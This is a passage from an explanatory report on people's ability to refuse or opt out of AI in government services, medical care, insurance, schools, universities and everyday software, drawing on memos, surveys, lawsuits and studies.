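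An agency can therefore say truthfully that nobody has to use its AI agent, even as avoiding it keeps getting harder. A pensioner with a free afternoon can wait on hold for an hour and a half, but a cleaner who is paid by the hour and has no phone signal at work may end up using the AI agent.

### The White House memos of 2024 and 2025

For a short time, the US government told its agencies to let people opt out of some uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. It covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights, including access to benefits. Agencies had to tell people when such a system contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable and lawful, let them "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative".

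Three features of the memo limited the opt-out:

- Agencies did not have to offer it for systems used solely to detect fraud or security incidents, or for criminal investigations.
- An agency's chief AI officer could waive it if the human alternative would be less fair, or if providing one would impose undue hardship on the agency.
- Individuals could not enforce it in court.

A federal program that worked like Michigan's would have fallen under the fraud exemption, although people falsely accused of fraud have good reason to want a human to handle their case. An AI phone agent that only answered general questions would probably have fallen outside the memo, because it makes no decisions. The fairness waiver is easier to defend, because if officials in one office turn down more minority applicants than a program does, sending people to those officials could expose them to more discrimination.

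Agencies had until December 2024 to comply. President Trump revoked the order behind M-24-10 after taking office in January 2025, and the budget office replaced the memo with M-25-21 that April. The new memo put uses that seriously affect people's rights or safety in a single "high-impact" category and gave agencies until April 2026 to meet its requirements. Agencies must test these systems, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train the staff who oversee them. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet the requirements unless they obtain a waiver.

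M-25-21 requires agencies to give people affected by a decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", but it does not require them to offer an opt-out. California lets businesses make the same substitution, and Britain made it when it replaced Article 22. In each case, it does not help people who did not want the program involved at all.

The administration wanted to remove obstacles to federal use of AI, and a parallel human service for every high-impact system would have been expensive. But agencies that could show the cost was too high could already get an undue hardship waiver under the 2024 memo, so repealing the requirement mainly helps agencies that could have afforded the human service.

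When the White House announced the 2024 memo, it gave as its leading example the right to refuse TSA's airport face scan without losing one's place in line. TSA has since kept that option as its own policy. If it ended the option now, no budget office rule would require it to show that manual checks were unfair or too costly.

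## Can a patient refuse AI in medical care?

A competent adult can refuse almost any medical treatment, even one that would save her life. But this right doesn't extend to the tools doctors use to decide what to recommend, so it gives her little control over AI. Whether anyone asks her about AI depends mostly on how visible it is. Doctors often ask before using note-taking software because it has to record her voice. Programs that read scans or predict which patients will get worse run on data the hospital already has, and hospitals seldom mention them. Insurers don't ask before using software to help judge whether to pay for her care.

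### Software that records the visit

The note-taking software, known as an AI scribe, usually runs on the doctor's phone. The doctor should correct the draft note before adding it to the patient's record. According to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026), 70% of physicians in the University of California, San Francisco health system used AI scribes in their daily work in 2026. At Kaiser Permanente, another large American health system, doctors used them in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months.

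AI scribes are probably the easiest medical AI to refuse, because the doctor can go back to writing the notes herself. One refusal also adds little to her work. Kaiser Permanente reports that scribes saved its doctors nearly 16,000 hours of documentation, which works out at about 23 seconds a visit. Doctors value the software for other reasons too. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 British GPs (family doctors) who used scribes, and 70% said the software reduced their mental effort.

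Practice varies on who asks the patient. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, reviewed what health care organisations had published and found that the doctor most commonly asks aloud at the visit. UC San Diego Health is stricter. It requires written consent every year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit, according to Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*

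Only 89 of the 141 British GPs routinely asked patients for consent to use the scribe. One who didn't ask compared it to the Dictaphone they had always used for referral letters. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), 15 of 17 family doctors around Toronto said it was a burden to introduce the scribe and get consent in a short appointment, and some skipped the introduction.

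### What patients say and what they do

Patients become less willing to accept an AI scribe as they learn more about it. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had already had a visit with one. After reading a brief description, 84 of them (81.6%) agreed to its use. Only 57 (55.3%) agreed after they were also told about the AI features, where the data would go and which companies were involved. These were survey answers from a small and mostly well-educated group, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but a drop this large is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

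In a larger survey, UC Davis Health in California emailed 9,171 patients before it introduced scribes and received 1,893 complete replies. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, 2025) reports that 48% expected a scribe to improve their visit, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make the visit worse. These answers don't show how many would consent to a scribe. The respondents were also older than the clinic's other patients, with 87% over 50 compared with about 45% of all patients. Younger respondents were more negative, with 20 of the 64 aged 30 or under expecting a worse visit.

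In another small survey, *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, 26 of 54 people said they would probably agree to an AI scribe if clinics made it opt-in, and 13 said they probably wouldn't.

Far fewer patients seem to refuse at the visit itself. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser in which under 0.5% of patients refused. Of the 89 British GPs who routinely asked, 79 estimated that no more than a tenth of their patients declined, though nobody checked those estimates against records. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative care, all 21 patients agreed.

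The best count of patients' recorded choices is for a different technology, ambient video monitoring. *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* (Godsey, Galloway and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 9,522 patients whose hospital asked to use cameras and sensors in their rooms. Only 1.9% refused, and another 2.2% had no recorded answer. Patients under 45 refused most often (3.2%), while patients aged 75 or over were the most likely to have no answer on file (3.3%), perhaps because some were too ill to give one. The hospital's system kept the monitoring off unless the record contained a yes, so patients with no answer were not monitored.

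The gap between the surveys and the visits has several possible causes. Some patients who dislike the idea of a scribe may trust it when a doctor they know uses it. Others may not have realized they had a choice, since the notice at Kaiser could be a sign instead of a conversation. Doctors also told Lawrence and colleagues that they used a "gut feeling" to avoid raising the scribe with patients they thought wouldn't like it. Refusing in person is also awkward, and one doctor asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A trial that randomly gave patients a short or a detailed explanation at real appointments would help separate these causes.

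Some patients may agree to an AI scribe and then say less. In the New York survey, 35% said they would censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was recording, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. A patient who doesn't mention her drinking because a scribe is recording also keeps it from her doctor, so this form of refusal could harm her more than declining the scribe.

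The risk is greatest in therapy. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), the policy analyst Nicole Alvarez warns that "a record of someone's lowest moments can be used against them". Lawrence and colleagues suggest that clinics tell patients about scribes before the visit and let them accept recording at an annual check-up, for example, but refuse it at a mental health appointment. Patients could then decide at home, which would make it easier to refuse.

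### The Sharp lawsuit

Consent does little to protect patients if a clinic's records can say they agreed when they didn't. Jose Saucedo alleges that this happened at Sharp HealthCare, which runs hospitals and clinics in San Diego. He had an appointment at one of its clinics in July 2025 and did not learn that it had been recorded until he read the notes. The notes stated that he "consented", but he says nobody had asked him.

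Saucedo sued in November 2025 and wants to represent other patients. According to de Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025), the complaint alleges that Abridge, the scribe Sharp adopted that April, automatically inserted the false statements into patients' charts. It also alleges that the clinic apologised, admitted the recording and told him the audio might stay on the company's servers for about a month. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order against using the scribe without proper consent.

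Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* explains that California law generally requires both patient and doctor to agree before software records their conversation. According to the complaint's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and state law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. If a court accepted both figures, Sharp could owe more than $500 million. Even a small chance of owing that much gives hospitals a much stronger reason to ask for consent than an unenforced policy does.

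Sharp has declined to comment on the case. It was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, and no court seems to have ruled on the allegations since. In its guidance, Abridge tells doctors to explain the recording and ask, "Is that okay with you?"

The allegation about automatic statements, if true, matters beyond Sharp because a template that adds "the patient consented" to every note would record consent from patients whom nobody asked, and any refusal rate calculated from such notes would be too low. A patient who wanted to prove the note wrong could also struggle to get the audio. Kaiser, for example, told The Markup that it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days. In 2026 a Washington judge held that patients have no right to the recording, which the judge likened to handwritten notes, according to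 the American Medical Association article *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

In April 2026 three other patients filed a class action against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in California over the same scribe (*Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). In November O'Brien (2026) reported a similar claim under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*. A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio also alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

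The claims in California and Pennsylvania rely on recording laws that would apply equally to a hidden tape recorder. In most American states, only one party to a conversation has to consent to recording, so the doctor's consent is enough. Recording laws also don't help a patient who objects to software that doesn't record her.

### Scans and risk scores in the background

Hospitals use AI to find suspicious areas on X-rays, mark urgent scans and estimate which patients may deteriorate. In 2020 the health news site STAT reported that a large Minnesota health system had used a program to help plan the discharge of tens of thousands of patients, few if any of whom knew about it. To realistically refuse AI, a patient must first know that it is being used.

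Informed-consent law rarely requires a hospital to tell patients that it uses AI in their care. It obliges doctors to explain the treatment they propose, its risks and the reasonable alternatives. British courts, and those in about half of American states, ask what would matter to a reasonable patient, while most other states ask what doctors normally disclose. Neither test fits AI well, because AI affects how the doctor reaches a recommendation, not what the treatment will do. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, concluded in 2020 that existing American doctrine gave little support to a general duty to disclose medical AI. Lawrence and colleagues note that many countries have no legal or ethical consensus on the question, although patients in one experiment strongly favoured being asked.

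The argument for disclosure is stronger when a program can seriously mislead a doctor. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A reasonable patient might well want to know that her doctor was relying on it, but she might care less about a program that only moved her scan up the queue.

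Some American states have begun to require health care providers to tell patients about their use of AI. Since September 2025, doctors in Texas have had to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, and a second Texas law has required health care providers to disclose AI used in treatment since January 2026. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write a message about a patient's health must label the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed the message. None of these laws requires a clinic to treat the patient without AI.

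The European Union's AI Act requires telling people about high-risk AI only for a list of uses that includes emergency triage. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so the requirement doesn't cover it. Article 22 of the GDPR usually doesn't apply either, because it covers only fully automated decisions and a doctor normally makes the final diagnosis.

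Professional guidance goes further than most law. The American Medical Association's 2023 principles call for disclosure when AI directly affects patient care or medical decisions. They don't bind hospitals, and one line in an admission form could arguably satisfy them.

### A right to refuse diagnosis by AI

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, two bioethicists, argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They argue that a doctor helps a patient work out what she values and act on it, and that AI could weaken that role. They also point to bias and to systems whose conclusions nobody can explain. A patient may also reasonably worry, they argue, about how AI will change health care as a whole, even if AI would serve her well.

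The argument about the doctor's role is persuasive for treatment planning, where a program might recommend the operation that adds the most months of life to a singer who would rather keep her voice. The argument is weaker for reading X-rays, since most patients never meet the radiologist. Bias and opacity are also uncertain grounds for preferring a human, because doctors have biases too and can't always explain their judgements. Much depends on whether anyone has tested the particular program on patients similar to the one being treated.

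The worry about health care as a whole has gained some support since 2020. A Polish study published in 2025 compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22%. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall, but doctors may also have lost some skill by relying on the software. If so, a patient who refuses AI could get a less skilled doctor than she would have had before clinics adopted it.

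That possibility also supports the main reply to Ploug and Holm, which is that patients who refuse AI may get worse care. The clearest evidence comes from a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to a system in which AI sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas for radiologists. In results published in 2025, the system with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, with about as many false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but a woman who refused the AI would probably be accepting a higher risk of a missed cancer.

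A defender of the right to refuse AI can answer that a woman may skip her mammogram altogether, which is riskier than having it read only by humans. If medicine respects that choice, it seems odd to forbid the smaller risk. But having two radiologists read her scan takes up their time, which skipping screening does not. The Swedish system cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, and a hospital that had reduced its staff accordingly might have nobody free to read her scan without AI. Ploug and Holm's right is therefore partly a claim on other people's work, unlike the right to refuse treatment, and that burden is part of the general dispute over a right to refuse AI.

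In a later paper, Ploug and Holm argued for a right to a second opinion on AI diagnoses. Hospitals could offer this more cheaply, because only patients who doubted a result would use it. But like other forms of human review, it would come only after the program had examined the scan.

### When an insurer uses AI

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. Software can approve simple requests, compare others with clinical guidelines or predict how long a patient will need care. The patient usually sees only a letter with the result.

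California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires that decisions about medical necessity be made "only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care ..." competent in the clinical issues (quoted in Sisson). An insurer can still use AI to sort requests or to provide analysis to the person who decides.

At least four other states passed laws on the subject in 2025:

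- Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part.
- Maryland bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care.
- Nebraska bars insurers from refusing care solely on the basis of AI, and requires them to disclose that they use it.
- Arizona has required a medical director to review such refusals individually since July 2026.

These laws don't protect many patients. About two-thirds of Americans with insurance from an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and more than half of the people on it are in private Medicare Advantage plans. State rules on denials generally don't apply to those plans either.

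Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's own circumstances and to have a suitable health professional review any denial of coverage on medical grounds. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare said a plan could not end payment for care just because an algorithm had predicted a shorter stay. It proposed further safeguards for AI that November but did not adopt them the following April.

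In January 2026 the federal government introduced AI review into traditional Medicare through WISeR, a pilot programme in six states. The programme pays technology companies a share of the savings to help screen requests for certain treatments, such as some knee operations. Only licensed clinicians can refuse a request. Patients cannot avoid the review, because their doctor must either submit the request in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment.

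A requirement for a human decision may give patients little more protection than the Polish clerks gave jobseekers if the human hardly looks. In a class action summarised by Georgetown Law, Californian patients allege that the national insurer Cigna wrongly refused claims by algorithm. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused with the help of the software. Cigna said that the tool only matched billing codes and did not use AI.

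Patients can avoid their insurer's software by paying for a service in full, because federal privacy rules then let them require the clinic not to tell the insurer about it. That could work for a blood test, but few people could afford a hip replacement this way. Changing insurers is cheaper, but without disclosure rules like Nebraska's, patients can't easily tell which insurers use AI.

For everyone else, the remedy is to appeal after a refusal, which few patients do. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people with plans bought through the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval that year, and the plans reversed 82% of those refusals. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved, and patients probably appealed the strongest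 cases. But a patient who doesn't appeal may well be accepting a refusal that her insurer would have reversed.

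## Can students and parents refuse AI in education?

Schools have more reason than clinics to turn down individuals who object to AI. A doctor can leave her note-taking software off for one patient without affecting the next, but a teacher with perhaps 25 children must find something else for one child to do if the family objects to a program the others are using. She has to do this while teaching the lesson. American parents have had more success where a whole district declined AI for all its pupils.

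### Lower Merion withdraws its opt-out

Lower Merion is a wealthy suburb of Philadelphia with about 8,600 public school pupils. The school district's dispute with parents is about laptops and tablets in general, and AI is only one of many complaints. But few cases show as clearly what can happen to an opt-out when many people try to use it.

The district began giving every pupil a device in 2011, and its rules told principals to accommodate families who did not want one. Yair Lev relied on those rules in the 2025–26 school year. His son used an iPad for the first few weeks of kindergarten, then did maths problems by hand while his classmates kept using theirs. Walsh (2026), in *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech*, reports that the boy called this his favourite part of the day.

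Lev started a petition for the right to refuse devices. It had more than 200 signatures in mid-April 2026 and more than 800 a month later. Some parents said the maths software rewarded children for clicking quickly. Other parents had children who watched films in class or fought with them at night over the school laptop.

Frank Ranelli, the superintendent, replied that a school could not keep a separate room for 20 or 30 objectors while everyone else worked differently. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lower Merion parents are in a standoff with the school district* (2026), another administrator, Megan Shafer, said that when the devices were new, teachers could give objectors the lessons they had taught before the devices arrived. Fifteen years later, teaching depended on the devices and the older way of teaching was gone, so the district could no longer promise "an equivalent experience for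 a child that opts out".

One mother, Carrie Palmisano, argued that opting out should be easy if children spent as little time on screens as the Lower Merion school district claimed. She was probably right about a second-grader who uses maths software for 20 minutes a day. Opting out would be harder for a teenager who does research and hands in homework on a laptop. Pennsylvania also requires pupils to take its state tests online from third grade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New technology policy at Lower Merion will scale back* (2026).

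Some parents who wanted less screen time still opposed the opt-out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lower Merion is considering screen time limits in schools* (2026) reported that Seth Ruderman asked whether five objectors in a grade would need their own classroom and teacher. An education professor at the same meeting feared a segregated school system.

The board repealed the old rules on 15 June by seven votes to two. Anna Shurak, who chairs its policy committee, said families had never had a general right to opt out, and that the rules only concerned families who had not signed agreements about taking devices home (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The Lower Merion school board repealed its technology policy*, 2026). The board may have meant that in 2011, but Lev's son had spent most of a year working without an iPad in class.

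On 17 August the board adopted a replacement with no opt-out. Children no longer get their own device until fifth grade, and suggested screen time is less than 30 minutes a day in grades three and four, rising to 120 minutes in high school. Parents who wanted less technology got some of what they asked for, but the district now sets the amount for every child.

### The parents' constitutional claim

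Seven families sued the district in federal court on 26 August. They argue that the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution lets them decline internet-connected devices at school. The Supreme Court has long read the amendment as protecting parents' right to direct their children's upbringing. The families want an injunction that restores the old accommodation. The district denies the allegations, and the court does not seem to have ruled on the request.

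The outcome probably depends on which legal test the court applies. If refusing a school laptop is part of a fundamental parental right, the district must show a compelling reason for its policy, as the families' lawyer contends. Otherwise, the policy only has to be rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and very few school policies fail that test. David Rubin, whose firm represents 115 New Jersey school districts, told Walsh that he did not give the families very high odds. He thinks elected boards have wide discretion over how schools teach, and voters can remove them.

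The families say they object to a teaching method and do not want a veto over what their children learn. They have a tactical reason to say so, since federal courts have usually rejected parents' challenges to the curriculum. But the district's whole case is that its lessons no longer work without the devices, so a judge may find it hard to separate method from content.

Recent Supreme Court decisions only partly help the families. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) the Court let parents withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with LGBTQ themes, but those parents had religious objections. In March 2026 it sided with California parents who wanted schools to tell them about a child's change of gender identity. That decision drew on the general parental right, but it was an emergency order. A law professor who supports the Lower Merion families told Walsh that their claim goes a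 step or two beyond both decisions.

Only three of the seven families still have children in the district's schools, according to *Parents demanding tech opt outs take their fight to Federal Court* (Jacobson, 2026). Lev says Ranelli told him that parents who objected were welcome to use private schools. At least one family has done so, but few parents elsewhere could afford to.

AI is a small part of the complaint. The families say that chatbots are readily available on school devices and can "impede learning" and "encourage cheating", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lower Merion's technology policy is an unconstitutional 'digital free-for-all'* (2026). If they win, a child could go without the laptop and its chatbots. The ruling would do much less for a parent who accepts the laptop but does not want an AI program to mark her daughter's essays.

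She is also asking for much less. Her daughter could use the same laptop in the same lesson, so the district's argument about parallel lessons hardly applies to her request. It does apply if the AI is built into the word processor. *Parents want tech banned from schools* (Lurye, 2026) reports that a second-grader told the Lower Merion board that Google Docs offered her suggestions about what to write, which she felt she did not need. If the school cannot switch such suggestions off, the only sure way to avoid them is to go without the device.

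In August the US education secretary, Linda McMahon, said parents should have the right to request an alternative if they think a classroom tool, especially an AI one, is wrong for their child. New York City gives jobseekers a similar right, but employers can refuse the request.

### Districts that decline for everyone

Many of the parents involved want more than individual opt-outs. Subashini Subramanian, of the Lower Merion group, called the opt-out "a means to an end" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lower Merion parents are continuing to confront the school board* (2026). Alexander Russo shares parents' worries about the software but criticizes individual opt-outs, predicting in *Shut up about edtech opt-outs* that they would cause havoc in classrooms. Both positions lead towards refusal by a whole district, which spares teachers from running two lessons.

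In early September 2026, the country's two largest school districts restricted students' use of AI within days of each other. New York City blocked it for about 600,000 children up to eighth grade and limited high school students to specific uses, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*. Los Angeles barred students of all ages from using it on school devices for the 2026–27 school year. In Chicago, school board candidates were signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

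Under these restrictions, children now get no chatbot at school by default, and parents who want one for their child there cannot opt in. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, warned that sweeping bans could take useful tools from pupils with special needs and those learning English. An opt-in would let those pupils keep the tools but would bring back the problem of different lessons in one room.

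Generative AI is also hard to remove. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, describes its spread through software that schools already use. Google Search shows AI summaries with its results by default. Some translation and text-to-speech programs rely on generative AI, as do some design features in PowerPoint and Canva. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the search summaries, but a child may well read one before remembering the rule.

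Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, told Klein that a district announcing a ban probably means it is turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems. Kelly Clancy, a New York mother who leads a group that campaigns for caution about AI in schools, says giving up because AI is everywhere is "a lazy argument". She expects restrictions to push companies into removing the worst features. If parents mainly fear that a chatbot will do their children's homework, a partial ban gives them most of what they want, at least while the children are at school.

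Both districts restricted what students use, which helps less when parents object to AI assessing their children. A teacher can still ask a chatbot to draft comments on an essay under a rule that covers only students. Rules about generative AI also leave out older programs that predict which pupils will fail. Wisconsin has used such a program for years, and The Markup reported in 2023 that when it predicted a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time.

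### What parents say they want

A July 2026 poll found strong support among parents for collective refusal. YouGov surveyed 2,000 parents of school-age children for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has argued for tighter rules on AI. The institute's *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reports that 75% supported and 25% opposed a policy "to pause the introduction of AI into schools".

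The result is hard to interpret. "Such a policy" refers to an earlier description that the Institute's article does not include. The two answers add up to 100%, so the figures show no undecided parents. The question also concerned introducing AI, and opposing a new tool is easier than taking away one that a child already likes. It did not offer an individual choice, so parents who would have preferred an opt-in had to pick a side.

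An earlier poll did ask about permission. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,511 parents of public school pupils in February 2026 for the National Parents Union, an advocacy group that wants parents to have more influence over schools. *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 79% wanted AI chatbots to require a parent's permission before a minor could use them, which amounts to an opt-in. The question covered chatbots generally, not only those at school. On AI tools in schools, 52% saw equal benefits and downsides.

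Of these parents, 47% also said their child's school had told them nothing about its AI policy, and 57% said nobody had asked for their views.

### Florida's draft rule

Florida's education department has proposed letting parents opt their child in or out of individual AI teaching tools at school. Under the draft described in The Capitolist's *Parental Choice Provided for Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools* (2026), a school would have to tell parents which tools it had approved, for which grades and subjects, and how children would use them. Parents could also limit the time their child spent on a tool and read the child's exchanges with it. Those who opted out would receive information about alternatives without AI.

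The rule was still a draft at the end of July, when the department was collecting comments before a meeting on 5 August. If the state adopts it, districts must comply by January. The reported text lets parents choose "in or out" but does not specify what happens to a child whose parents never reply. Busy parents and those who read little English are probably the least likely to reply, so the default would affect their children most.

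The draft would meet the first condition of a realistic refusal, knowledge, better than almost any other American rule on AI. It is weaker on providing an alternative, because "non-AI tools" could mean another program on the same laptop, and telling families about a tool does not give a student time with a teacher. Teachers would also have to do much of the extra work. If a school approves three AI tools and families can accept or reject each one, a single class could have eight combinations of permissions, and more if families also set time limits. A teacher who faces several of these combinations might well drop the tools for everybody, including students whose families had accepted them.

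### The reading test in New Mexico

Schools can excuse a child from an AI test more easily than from an AI lesson, because a teacher can assess one child at a time. Since the 2025–26 school year, New Mexico has required its public schools to use Amira from kindergarten to second grade. The AI program listens to children read aloud, catches their mistakes and screens them for dyslexia. Parents worried that the company was keeping recordings of children's voices and using them to train commercial products.

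In the summer of 2026, two school districts refused an AI reading assessment required by their state. Robbins (2026), in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*, reports that Santa Fe paused the program and planned to use i-Ready, another computer test but one that does not record voices, if the state gave no guidance by mid-August. Los Alamos switched to DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives in person. Santa Fe's plan would satisfy a parent worried about recordings, but a parent who did not want software to judge her child's reading at all would need a test like the one Los Alamos chose.

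Albuquerque, the state's largest district, kept Amira. Its deputy superintendent pointed to the highest first- and second-grade reading scores since at least 2021, but without a comparison group, it's unclear how much the program contributed. Sally DeRadke, whose child was about to start second grade there, wanted the school to check for learning difficulties but said, "I just don't want them using an AI tool to assess my child."

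Her request would take the school little time. If a teacher needs ten minutes to test one child's reading, testing a class of 25 by hand would take more than four hours, but testing two objectors would take 20 minutes. A school could do that several times a year, and much of the argument about parallel lessons would no longer apply. But the state had made Amira compulsory, so neither the teacher nor the district could easily agree to the request. Only a refusal by the whole district had led to an alternative. The state education department said in August that it was preparing guidance with "options" for schools.

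Federal law gives parents like DeRadke limited control. Companies normally need a parent's consent to collect personal data online from a child under 13, but under Federal Trade Commission guidance a school can consent in the parent's place if the company uses the data only for education. Training a commercial product on the recordings would probably go beyond educational use, so it matters what Amira did with them.

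### University students and staff

University students can object to AI on their own behalf, but their universities make most decisions about it before they enrol. In February 2025 California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff across its 23 campuses, at a reported cost of about $17 million over 18 months. A contract like this does not oblige anyone to use ChatGPT, but a lecturer may set an assignment that requires it. A student who objects then needs the lecturer to accept the work done another way.

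Some universities now require students to learn about AI. Ohio State University is building "AI fluency" into every undergraduate degree, starting with students who entered in 2025. Purdue University has made an "AI working competency" a graduation requirement for students who enter from autumn 2026. Neither seems to offer objectors a general exemption.

Universities have long made reluctant students take statistics, so a required course on AI is less unusual than it may sound. A student can learn how a language model works and where it fails without approving of it. She has a better case for an exemption if she must use a commercial chatbot to graduate, because she would have to give a company her data and do what she objects to.

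Students who avoid AI can still be suspected of using it. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check essays for copying, added an AI detector in 2023. Vanderbilt University turned it off that August. The university had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so even at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Stanford researchers found the same year that seven detectors wrongly labeled, on average, 61% of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Both detectors and chatbots have changed since then.

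Students usually cannot keep their essays out of an AI detector, because the university makes them submit their work through a system that includes one. A student accused of using AI can show her drafts if she kept them. Handwritten and oral exams avoid detectors, but they suit students who dislike AI better than those who write slowly or freeze when questioned.

Proctoring software for online exams films students through their webcams and flags behaviour such as looking away from the screen as suspicious. In 2022 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that Cleveland State University had violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches by making a student show his bedroom to the camera before a chemistry test. The ruling did not cover the software's flagging of behaviour, and the constitutional ban does not bind private universities.

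Dutch students had less success. In 2020 a court let the University of Amsterdam use proctoring software while the pandemic kept exam halls closed. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at another university, VU Amsterdam, said its proctoring software struggled to detect her face. In 2023 the Netherlands' human rights institute found that the software had not discriminated against her, but faulted the university's handling of her complaint. Now that campuses are open, a supervised exam room is an obvious human alternative, though a distance learner might have to travel for hours to reach it.

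Students have even less say over how their lecturers use AI. In 2025 Ella Stapleton, a student at Northeastern University in Boston, found traces of ChatGPT in her lecturer's notes and asked for more than $8,000 of her tuition back. The university refused.

Lurye describes a Vermont bill that would let teachers, as well as parents, decline to use classroom technology. In 2025 the American Association of University Professors called for academics to have a real ability to opt out of AI. Lecturers already have more freedom than schoolteachers to keep AI out of their courses, because universities mostly let them choose how to teach. But a lecturer can also use that freedom to build a course around AI, and a student who objects may then have to drop the course.

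## Can people switch off AI in the software and jobs they already have?

A student can drop a course built around AI, but many people encounter AI in software they chose years ago for other reasons. Some companies provide one switch that turns off nearly all of it, while others provide no switch. Employees usually have less choice than consumers, because an employer can make AI part of the job.

### AI that arrives by update

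Most office programs, email services and search engines now depend on the internet, so a company can change them for every user at once. Someone who has kept her recipes in the same note-taking app for ten years may open it and find a new button for having AI write them. She can switch to another app, but she would have to move her recipes. If she stays, the feature will be on by default, and she may not be able to turn it off.

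Companies have added AI to much of the software people use every day, including Google's search engine, which now shows AI summaries. Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to home subscriptions for Word and Excel in January 2025, and Meta added an assistant to WhatsApp two months later. On Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, holding down the power button opens Google's Gemini. *Not everyone wants to use AI* (Bekele, 2025) quotes Julie Carpenter, a specialist in how people interact with AI, who calls such additions "an interesting form of consent collapse".

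Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, studied how companies design these features. Over four months from September 2024, they gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 apps, drawing on their own use and on contributions from friends, colleagues and people who answered an appeal on the social network Mastodon. They included only software that had previously worked without generative AI. They then compared these examples with an existing catalogue of "deceptive patterns", interface designs that steer people towards choices that suit the company.

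AI features often appeared in the most prominent places on the screen, with coloured or animated icons among plain black and white ones. Snapchat pinned its assistant above users' chats with friends and gave users no way to remove it. Other apps interrupted people with pop-ups, or let them answer only "maybe later". The researchers also criticise sparkle icons and names such as Copilot, which present the software as magic or as a helpful colleague and draw attention away from its faults.

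Notion, an app for notes and databases, shows how several of these patterns add up. Suppose a user wants to set up a list of her clients:

1. She creates a database, and Notion includes an "AI summary" field by default, though it leaves out many other kinds of field.
2. She opens the menu to remove it. Other fields have a "delete" option, but this one has only "ignore".
3. She goes back to her notes and presses the space bar, which opens the AI assistant. Other keyboard commands start with a slash, a key she is much less likely to press by accident.
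4. She selects a few words to format, and the buttons nearest her cursor are for AI.

Each of these costs her a second or two, but most of them will happen again tomorrow.

The researchers looked specifically for intrusive AI, so their collection cannot show how common it is, and they give no percentages for that reason. Some of the designs had changed before the study came out. The researchers do not accuse companies of meaning harm, and they accept that most users know they are using AI, so "deceptive" is not quite the right word. A large button is not much worse than an advertisement, but a menu with no way to decline is harder to defend, and so are the five steps that users of the social network X needed to stop the company training AI on their data.

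### What people can switch off

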